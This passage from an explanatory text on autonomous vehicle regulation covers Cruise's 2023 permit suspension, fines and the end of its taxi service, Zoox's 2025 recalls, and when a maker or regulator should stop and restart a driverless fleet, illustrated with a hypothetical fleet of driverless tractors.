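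California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. On 26 October, Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Its chief executive resigned that month.

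Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that it had found no intent to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Staff had meant to show the video without explaining it. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. It resumed driving in other cities with people at the wheel, but its driverless taxis never returned to San Francisco. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

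Nobody could have foreseen this accident from a crash rate. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. This one crash revealed a design mistake shared by the whole fleet. The omissions probably did as much damage as the crash, because a regulator that relies on a company's own reports has little other evidence if it stops believing them.

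### Stopping and restarting

The maker can usually stop a fleet fastest, because it has the data and can change the software remotely. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then repair the vehicles. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it has to establish the defect first, which can take months. An authority that issues permits can act sooner, as California's did, because the company needs its permission to operate.

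There is a good argument for requiring less evidence to stop a system than to admit it. The maker had to show that the system was safe, so serious doubt about that evidence should be enough to stop it. But stopping driverless tractors also puts people at risk if ordinary tractors replace them. In the earlier comparison, rollovers killed or seriously injured 12 drivers of ordinary tractors each year, so about one driver will die or be seriously hurt for every month that ordinary tractors replace the 1,000 driverless ones. Even a fleet that exactly meets its permitted rates would set off at least one of the three triggers in about one year in nine, so the maker shouldn't ground every tractor whenever that happens.

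Ratiu and colleagues treat grounding the fleet as the extreme case and list milder responses, such as lowering the speed or closing off certain areas. The tractor's maker might halve the speed near footpaths if the first indicator was breached, and withdraw only the tractors that failed their daily checks. A joint miss would justify stopping the whole fleet until the maker knew the cause, because any tractor might repeat the miss.

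Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued two recalls in quick succession in 2025. On 8 April, one of its empty cars in Las Vegas wrongly predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep moving, and the two collided. Zoox paused all driverless operation, corrected the software, resumed, and recalled 270 vehicles. On 8 May, an e-scooter rider ran into another empty Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car began to move again but did not touch the rider. Zoox issued the second recall to keep its cars still when someone might be lying next to them.

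The April fix dealt with the cause of the April crash, which was reason enough to resume. But the May incident nearly repeated what had happened to Cruise's victim 19 months earlier, and the cause of that accident was public. A maker that wants to restart should therefore show that it has found the cause, that the corrected system passes tests designed around that cause, and that it has looked for related faults, including those other companies have reported. The tractor's maker should write these conditions down before the first sale, when it isn't yet losing money each day the tractors are idle.
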